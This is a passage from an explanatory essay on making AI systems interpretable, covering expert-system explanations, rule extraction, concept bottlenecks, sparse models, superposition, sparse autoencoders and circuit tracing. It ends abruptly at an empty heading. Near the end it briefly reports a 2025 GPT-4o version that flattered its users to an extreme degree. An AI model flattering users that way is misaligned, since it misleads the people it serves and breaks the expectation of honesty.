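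The steps could also mislead. Some lines of the trace recorded that the program had moved a condition from one list to another. No doctor would think of this bookkeeping as medical reasoning, but it appeared in the explanation because it was in the code.

Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advisor and kept a record of how it did so. People gave XPLAIN facts about causes and general principles. One principle was that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a finding that can cause the same dangerous effect. XPLAIN searched its facts for such findings and found two, high calcium and low potassium, which can each disturb the heart's rhythm as too much digitalis does. It then wrote a check for each into the advisor. When a doctor asked why the advisor had asked for the potassium level, it could describe the danger. If the doctor then asked about calcium, it replied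 that the reasoning was the same.

The old advisor had separate checks for calcium, potassium and several other conditions, but it didn't represent the intermediate concept they shared, even though people had written every line. Swartout writes that this sort of reasoning had been "compiled out". The count is similarly missing from Minsky's long list of alarm combinations.

MYCIN had the same weakness. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that they lacked much of what a student needs. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but the rule does not give these reasons. MYCIN also could not explain why it considered one hypothesis before another, which often depended only on the order in which the rules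 had been entered.

Clancey found that physicians often could not give the missing reasons why the rules they followed were correct, or gave them slowly and tentatively. He took this to mean that they had not consciously worked through those reasons in the first place. If so, a system built from an expert's rules may have the expert's blind spots too.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

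Even when every part of a system has a name, there may be too many parts to read. "Large networks are daunting", as Sevilla puts it, because nothing in a big graph shows which parts matter for a given question. A user would need a program to find the relevant part, and how quickly it can do that depends on the type of model.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types of model in this way. All of them take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer:

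- A *decision diagram* is a flow chart of questions about single inputs, which never asks the same question twice on one path. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin.
- A *perceptron* adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. The rule for the four alarms is a perceptron with four weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.
- A *multilayer network* also has hidden neurons.

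The researchers asked how hard it is to answer certain questions about a model's decisions, which they call explainability queries. Suppose alarms A, C and D are on, B is off, and the system acts. The *smallest change* that would reverse this decision is to switch off two alarms. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. The smallest one here has two inputs, such as "A and C are on". *Counting completions* means fixing some inputs and counting how many settings of the rest make the system act. With A on, it acts for seven of the eight settings of B, C and D.

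These questions are easy with four alarms. The table shows how hard they can become in the worst case as models grow.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
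| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding one. Such a method would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, and checking a proposed solution to a problem in this class can itself be a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

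No one knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, the polynomial entries in the table are easier than the rest. The gap between decision diagrams and multilayer networks in the second row depends on the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

On these assumptions, every query is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for multilayer networks, but simpler models are not always easier to query. Counting completions exactly is as hard for a perceptron as for a multilayer network, although a good approximation is easy to compute for a perceptron. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the standard example of a readable model. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, for networks whose weights have few digits, the smallest change is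 harder to find with 36 layers than with six, assuming that a further hierarchy of problems does not collapse.

The researchers do not claim to have captured what people mean by interpretable. Their results measure time relative to the size of the model, and a readable type of model may need to be enormous. For example, a perceptron needs only twenty weights to express the rule "act if at least ten of twenty alarms are on", but a decision tree needs at least 184,756 branches that end in "act", one for each term in the rule's written-out formula. A program could answer queries about that tree in polynomial time, even though the tree would be too large for anyone to read.

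If branches are allowed to rejoin, 110 questions are enough, because only the number of alarms found on so far and the number found off matter. Each question corresponds to one pair of these running totals, so the diagram now includes the count, though a reader still has to notice it.

### Copying a network into a tree

Many people already have a network that works and would like a readable version of it. In the 1990s, researchers developed many ways of extracting rules from trained networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents one called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by running inputs through the network and using its outputs, without looking at its weights.

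TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and labels each one with the network's output, even when that output is wrong. It then finds the question that best separates examples with different labels, splits them into two groups, and repeats the process within each group. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples as the groups shrink. TREPAN can generate new examples that fit the group and run the network on them to get their labels, so it uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It extends the tree where it expects the largest gain in agreement with the network, based on how many cases reach a branch and how often the tree disagrees with the network there.

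The questions can have the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" The rule for the four alarms would fit into one such question. Craven and Shavlik say that earlier methods that could only join conditions with "and" usually produced rule sets far too complex to understand. TREPAN does better partly because its designers built counting into the questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They capped each tree at 15 questions. In the table, an "ordinary tree" is one that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data. "Agreement" is how often TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network.

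| Task | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Agreement | Questions, ordinary tree | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

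The cap on questions keeps the trees readable but makes them agree less with the network. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven. A larger tree could match the network more closely, but Craven and Shavlik warn that in some domains only a very large tree would match it closely.

Agreement between the tree and the network also shows only that they give the same answers, which two systems can do for different reasons. TREPAN's tree tests only the inputs, so it does not show which intermediate concepts the network uses. Minsky expected one part of a mind to form this kind of rough outside model of another. A network that explained itself by reading from such a tree would be confabulating, though the explanation could still be useful.

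Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people should not rely on copies like this when a decision could seriously harm someone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models instead. If a tree like the one in the promoter result explained decisions about people, one person in seven would get reasons for a decision the network did not make. In an interpretable model, the steps that produce the decision also explain it, as they did in MYCIN.

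*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes the usual objection that this approach sacrifices accuracy. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model and complains that most people never try to build an interpretable one. TREPAN's results partly support this view. On the heart-disease data, the ordinary tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, but TREPAN found a readable tree that made up 10.8 of those points, so the standard method had missed a much better tree. However, TREPAN needed the network to find that tree, and the network was still between 1.4 and 3 points more accurate than TREPAN's trees on all four tasks.

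The objection that built-in abstractions hurt performance is much stronger for images and text than for data whose inputs already mean something, such as a patient's age or a vote in Congress. A short list of questions about inputs like these can be both accurate and readable. A single pixel or fragment of a word means very little, and the useful concepts have to be built from thousands of them. No system of hand-written rules comes close to a large language model at writing, translating or programming, so anyone who wants explicit concepts for such tasks has to find a way to get them into a network.

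### Labelled concepts inside a network

A *concept bottleneck model* does this by splitting a network into two parts. The first takes an image, say a knee X-ray, and gives a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "bone spurs". The second predicts how severe the arthritis is from those scores alone. People label the training images with both the concepts and the final answers. In the basic version, each concept has its own neuron, as in the local scheme that Hinton and colleagues described.

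*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared several ways of training the two parts, separately or together, and found that the resulting models were about as accurate as standard networks. The design also makes causal tests easy. A radiologist who thinks the model has missed a bone spur can change the bone-spur score and see whether the prediction changes. But the first part is still an ordinary network, so the scores can show that the model found bone spurs but not how it recognised them.

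The scores can also carry more than their labels suggest. Suppose a bottleneck for the four alarms has labels for A and B only. Knowing those two is not enough to apply the rule "at least two". The best possible guess would be right for thirteen of the sixteen inputs. But the scores are decimals, and the first part could learn to use them like this:

| | The system should act | The system should not act |
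|---|---|---|
| A is on | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| A is off | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Every score, when rounded to 0 or 1, correctly shows whether alarm A is on. But the second part can use the decimals to make the right decision for all sixteen inputs. A user would see "A is on, B is off, so act" and not know that the decision also depended on C and D.

Researchers call this *information leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines one form of it using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This form of leakage occurs when the model's score for a concept, Ĉ, reveals more about the final answer, Y, than the true concept label, C, does, that is, when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

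Rounding the scores before passing them on would stop the trick with the decimals, but not all leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that rounded scores can still leak information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task, since their labels are free to carry something else. Preventing all leakage also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the alarm example, the model cannot do better than thirteen out of sixteen without leakage.

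Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a task will need. In an experiment on bird photographs, removing concepts reduced accuracy most in the models that allowed the least leakage. Language models can now propose and label concepts automatically, but the resulting bottlenecks still usually perform worse than opaque networks. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore recommends accepting some leakage and training the model to still answer correctly when a person sets all the concepts to their true values.

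That would deal with a common complaint about leakage, that correcting a score by hand can also erase the hidden information and make the answer worse, but it does less for explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This is true of explaining the correct answer, which depends on concepts the model lacks. But if nothing leaks, the model's own answer depends only on the listed concepts, so the list fully accounts for the step from concepts to answer. A leaky model is more accurate, but its list leaves out part of what decided the answer.

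### Networks with few connections

Designers can also give a network a structure that encourages it to keep its concepts apart, without choosing those concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had too few connections to easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

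The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

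One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model produces. Nobody had specified either concept in advance, and the researchers named them afterwards.

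A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The researchers found that the model averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting open brackets. If that is right, a very long inner list should dilute the average and cause the model to close it with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error when the researchers tested it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the circuit would be, because the explanation predicted an error that the researchers had not yet seen.

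These successes are on a small scale. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day working out each one by hand. On harder tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several neurons that also had other functions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given model size, sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

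In July 2026, a successor study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. It covered a sparse model from the OpenAI study, a matched pair of models (one sparse, one ordinary) trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. The work makes sparse models easier to interpret but does not reduce the compute needed to train them.

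A sparse model might still help people understand an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They gave the ordinary model text that began with a double quotation mark, changed the quote-type value in the sparse model to "single", and used a bridge to translate that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, but here the features must also work as parts of a functioning language model.

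## The view that abstractions are packed together and a second model can separate them

Sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues take a lot of compute to train. It would take less to train a network normally and have a second model separate its concepts afterwards. Most attempts to do this start from a hypothesis about why the concepts are mixed.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The alarm network's neurons are mixed too, but turning the axes separates its two quantities. The *superposition hypothesis* describes a harder case, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so no turn of the axes can give each feature its own axis.

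In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks that do this. In the smallest useful case, a network has to store three features in two numbers. The features can be drawn as three arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are on. To read a feature back, it measures how far the total reaches along that feature's arrow. An arrow reaches 1 along itself and −0.5 along each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A last step, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

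| Features on | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the network recovers the input perfectly. With two on, it outputs half the correct value for each. With all three on, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if none were on.

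Packing features like this is worthwhile only if they rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. If the network instead gave two features an axis each and ignored the third, its squared error would be 1 whenever the third was on, or p on average. The triangle's error is 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.004, against 0.05 for ignoring a feature. If each is on half the time, the triangle is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Most concepts a language model needs are rare, since few sentences are about any given bridge or chemical.

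The ReLU matters as much as the rarity. Elhage and colleagues compared two networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then try to reconstruct x. One computes Wᵀh + b, where b is a list of adjustable offsets, and the other applies a ReLU to that result. Without the ReLU, the two readouts of −0.5 count as errors even when only one feature is on, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. The ReLU sets negative readouts to zero, so negative interference causes no error as long as the other features are off.

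These networks learned from invented data, in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. One network had two dimensions to represent five features. When most features were nonzero at once, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was nonzero only 5 per cent of the time, it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so at length 1 each feature would add 0.31 of its value to the output for each neighbour. The network learned a negative offset, which removed some of this leakage but also weakened the true signal, and it learned longer arrows to compensate.

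A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers could therefore hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network may be noisily simulating a much larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

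We know that the toy networks pack features together because the researchers put the features into the data themselves. They call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, where nobody has a list of the true features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but the alarm network shows that they can also arise without it.

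### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are in superposition, recovering them means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. In the triangle, raising all three features by the same amount leaves the point where it is, because the three arrows cancel. The point for "first feature on" could therefore come from the feature values (1, 0, 0), but also from (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) or (2, 1, 1). If features are rarely on together, the best guess is (1, 0, 0), because it has the fewest features on.

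A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to make such guesses, and it has to learn the directions of the arrows at the same time. It takes an activation a, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes:

- z = σ(aW_enc + b_enc)
- â = zW_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds offsets, and applies a function σ that sets small values to zero. The result, z, has one number for each feature and is many times longer than the activation. The second line is the decoder. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by that feature's number in z, to get a reconstruction â. Training changes the weights of both parts to lower a loss. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe in *Steering LLMs?*, it is

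L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty of λ for each nonzero feature.

Suppose the decoder has already learned the three arrows, and the activation is exactly the first one. The answer (1, 0, 0) reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of λ. The answer (2, 1, 1) is just as accurate, but its penalty is 3λ. Leaving every feature at zero avoids the penalty but gives a reconstruction error of 1. At λ = 0.1, the first answer has the lowest total of error and penalty, but if λ is above 1, leaving every feature at zero does. Researchers set λ, so they partly decide which features the method finds.

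The encoder is also too simple to solve the puzzle exactly. When the first two features are on, (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest exact answer that uses no negative numbers. But an encoder with only one layer of weights cannot output 1 for a feature both when it is on alone and when it is on with either of the others. A sparse autoencoder can therefore get the strengths of features wrong even with a perfect dictionary.

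### Naming what comes out

The autoencoder returns directions and numbers without names. The usual way to name a feature is to collect passages on which it is active and have a language model write one sentence about what they share. A language model then uses that sentence to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of the predictions becomes the feature's score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that this score mixes the clarity of the feature with the quality of its explanation, so a clear feature with a badly written explanation scores poorly.

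A feature's name can also fit every passage that activates it even if the feature is often inactive when the named concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes a feature's *specificity*, how likely the concept is to be present when the feature is active, from its *sensitivity*, how likely the feature is to be active when the concept is present. Reading the passages that activate a feature tests only specificity. To test sensitivity, Anthropic's researchers had a version of Claude, the company's language model, rate how relevant each of several concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. They concluded that the features did not match their labels perfectly, and found some evidence that several features together covered a broad topic.

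Better names for features can make them more useful for steering a model. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words like "baseball", and looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. To test whether a feature had a causal effect, they held it at a high value while the model followed unrelated instructions, then checked whether the tagged concept appeared in the text. On AxBench, a benchmark for this kind of steering, sparse autoencoders had previously done worse than simple alternatives. With the new labels, they came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, though prompting the model to include the concept still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result doesn't cover the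 rest of the dictionary.

Sparse autoencoders partly address the complaint that observers find only the concepts they thought to look for, because nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts. But observers still use their own concepts to name what it finds. If a network relies on an abstraction people have no word for, the autoencoder may find its direction, but the label will still be wrong.

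### Millions of features, and what they missed

Sparse autoencoders became prominent in 2023, when Anthropic applied one to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and got more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences. In 2024, the company did the same with a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a very high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge regardless of the topic.

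That work produced millions of features, but they covered only part of the information stored in the model. In *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, notes that a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features. Most of them would be so rare in the training text that an affordable autoencoder might never find them. This estimate assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature, but a model could also store such facts as combinations of more general features.

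Another way to estimate what an autoencoder leaves out is to replace the original activation with its reconstruction and see how much worse the network performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, reported that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This means the autoencoders left out information that the models used to predict text.

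### Tracing one answer through the features

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic connected features into *attribution graphs*, which map the steps from a particular prompt to a particular output.

Their features come from a *transcoder*, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder uses the input of a block of neurons to predict the block's output, again with only a few features active at a time. In the researchers' version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the neuron blocks from that layer on. They could then replace the original blocks with the transcoder. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, and with it in place, the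 model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80 per cent confident.

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output as an "error node", and they freeze the attention pattern (which tokens pass information to which). The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the researchers made it match, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

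With attention frozen, the strength of an arrow in the graph is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight that connects the two features. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow adds 1.5 to the second feature's total input, which is the sum of all its incoming arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A pruning step removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

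One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Features that are active inside acronyms also contribute. The graph looks a little like MYCIN's history tree, but MYCIN recorded its own steps as it ran, while researchers infer this model's steps from an approximate copy of it.

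Ameisen and colleagues checked the inference by changing the strength of features inside the original model and testing whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the changes were generally of the predicted kind, with some deviations. This supports the main paths in a graph more than the exact strength of each arrow.

The graphs leave several things unexplained. An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so a graph can show that the missing part mattered but not what it was or where it came from. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the researchers had more trouble reading the connections that hold across all prompts, because superposition fills these with interference. Freezing attention hides why the model moved information from one word to another. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence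 in the graph, and the researchers suspect that its real role was to direct attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features too and adds the result to the graphs.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced a free version of the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and graphs for open models, reports that several groups have since built their own versions.

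### Are features really directions?

Both sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume that features are directions, that few are active at once, and that the dictionary is large enough to hold them. Olah's coffee shop example gives a reason to doubt the third assumption. The second is hard to test with these tools. Ameisen and colleagues found that around a hundred of their transcoder's millions of features were active per token, but they had trained it to keep that number low.

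The first assumption is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Elhage and colleagues cite a well-known result with word vectors, the lists of numbers that early language networks assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction. They also argue that directions are the natural format for a neural network, because nearly all of its arithmetic is weighted sums, which can read a direction in a single step. The successful birth-year edits in Llama-2-7B are also consistent with the hypothesis.

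Other concepts need more than one dimension. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday (0.62, −0.78). These two days have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to tell them apart. A straight line from Monday to Thursday also misses the days between them. Its midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from every day, whereas the path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

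Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements like this in Llama-3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) To test whether the curves affect the model's behaviour, they moved its activations step by step from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly and predictably. So the model's behaviour depends on position along the curve, and the shape is not just a by-product of how the researchers drew it.

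A sparse autoencoder can still cover a curve with straight directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the study from the company where most of the researchers work, describes three ways:

- *Compact capture*: a small group of features acts as coordinates for the whole curve.
- *Shattering*: each feature covers one spot on the curve.
- *Dilution*: a moderate number of features cover overlapping stretches of different sizes.

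In tests on synthetic data with 512 features, Bhalla and colleagues got the best compact capture when the autoencoder used about four features per input. In real language models, they found dilution. For example, one feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the temperature curve, and another, about extreme heat, is active at the opposite end. Both labels are correct, but neither is enough to tell that the model places all temperatures on a single scale. Someone reading the features one by one would miss this abstraction, just as a reader of Minsky's long formula would miss the count.

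This also suggests why turning up a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve, as with the point between Monday and Thursday. Different training runs might cut the same curve into different pieces, which would make features unstable from run to run. Bhalla and colleagues try to reassemble the curves by searching for features whose activity is statistically linked and treating each group as one object. This recovered the known shapes in their invented data, and in Llama it found curves nobody had been looking for.

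Curved features contradict only part of the hypothesis. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah says that the 2022 definition conflated two claims. The first is that every feature has a single dimension, which the circle of weekdays contradicts. The second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which can also be true of a circle. The network can add the weekday circle to whatever else it is storing, and each day still has its own direction. Olah considers the second claim the important one, because without it researchers would have to rethink what a network's weights mean. The evidence on curved features does not refute that claim, but it means that a single entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is often only part of a concept.

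### Useful without being complete

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly as practical tools. In one study, fellows of MATS, a research training programme, found that simple methods worked about as well as sparse autoencoders for finding misleading patterns in data and spotting poor-quality datasets, two uses that had initially seemed promising.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, defend a narrower role for sparse autoencoders. They divide the published results by whether the researcher already knew the concept. To detect or change a known concept, such as a birth year, a researcher can label examples and train a probe for it, so there is little reason to expect a general dictionary to do better. But a dictionary of candidate concepts is a good place to start when a researcher wants to learn how two sets of texts differ and has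 no known concept to label. The dictionary need not be complete, because a person can check each suggestion by other means.

Peng and colleagues say that this distinction cleanly separates the failures from the successes. The MATS study suggests the separation is less clean, because finding a misleading pattern in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and simple methods performed about as well there too. The defence is therefore most convincing where no simpler method is known to work, and each new use needs its own comparison.

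In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, defends interpretability research more broadly. Some sceptics hold that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Others say the field has produced no improvements, but he lists several, including network designs that came from studying how models copy patterns in text. He advises judging interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole field.

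This is a defence of interpretability in general. Potts also helped create AxBench, the benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did badly, and finds the record on AI safety disappointing: "I still don't have a success story to point to here." His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without identifying any circuit or feature. The comparison with biology shows that the project is reasonable to attempt, but it does not establish that directions are the right parts to look for in a network.

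The main laboratories have drawn different conclusions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic still develops sparse autoencoders. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. Bhalla and colleagues criticize sparse autoencoders but mention that OpenAI has used them to debug deployed models. They also cite a study that applied them to a network trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical marks that help control genes. The features suggested possible biological markers that researchers can test in the laboratory.

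## The view that single neurons are already readable

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they thought a network's own neurons were too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped spread that belief but gave it up in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in current networks have one recognisable job, so researchers can read a network directly instead of training a second model to untangle it.

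### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network puts both on one neuron because they rarely interfere, and the pairing has no further meaning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata looked at the neuron again and concluded that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

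Researchers had already looked for a feature that cats and cars share. An introductory page on the forum LessWrong, *what are polysemantic neurons*, explains that if a neuron detects such a feature, other things that have it should activate the neuron too. In experiments on neurons like this one, only cats and cars did. The V-shape explanation needs to pass the same test with other V shapes, such as collars and gables. Cammarata could reply that the V must have a certain texture or position, but each added condition makes "V shape" a less informative name for what the neuron detects.

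Cammarata also withdraws a second piece of classic evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of these neurons and that later neurons read it back out. He now reports that nothing reads that combination. If so, the combination is not one of the network's abstractions. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

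Cammarata's main new evidence is a retrained version of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the new version easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts to share them in the original, the same should have happened in the new version, which is no larger.

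A sceptic could object that this network was never very short of neurons. It only has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and its last layer has about 1,000 neurons, whereas a language model needs vastly more concepts. Cammarata replies that he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could read them all. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones, separate neurons covered specific kinds. A network with too few neurons may therefore use broader concepts rather than combine unrelated ones, such as cars and cats, in a single neuron.

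*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence against this view. In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than the improvements Cammarata relies on, so the result limits his claim to well-designed networks but does not refute it.

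### How a neuron grows

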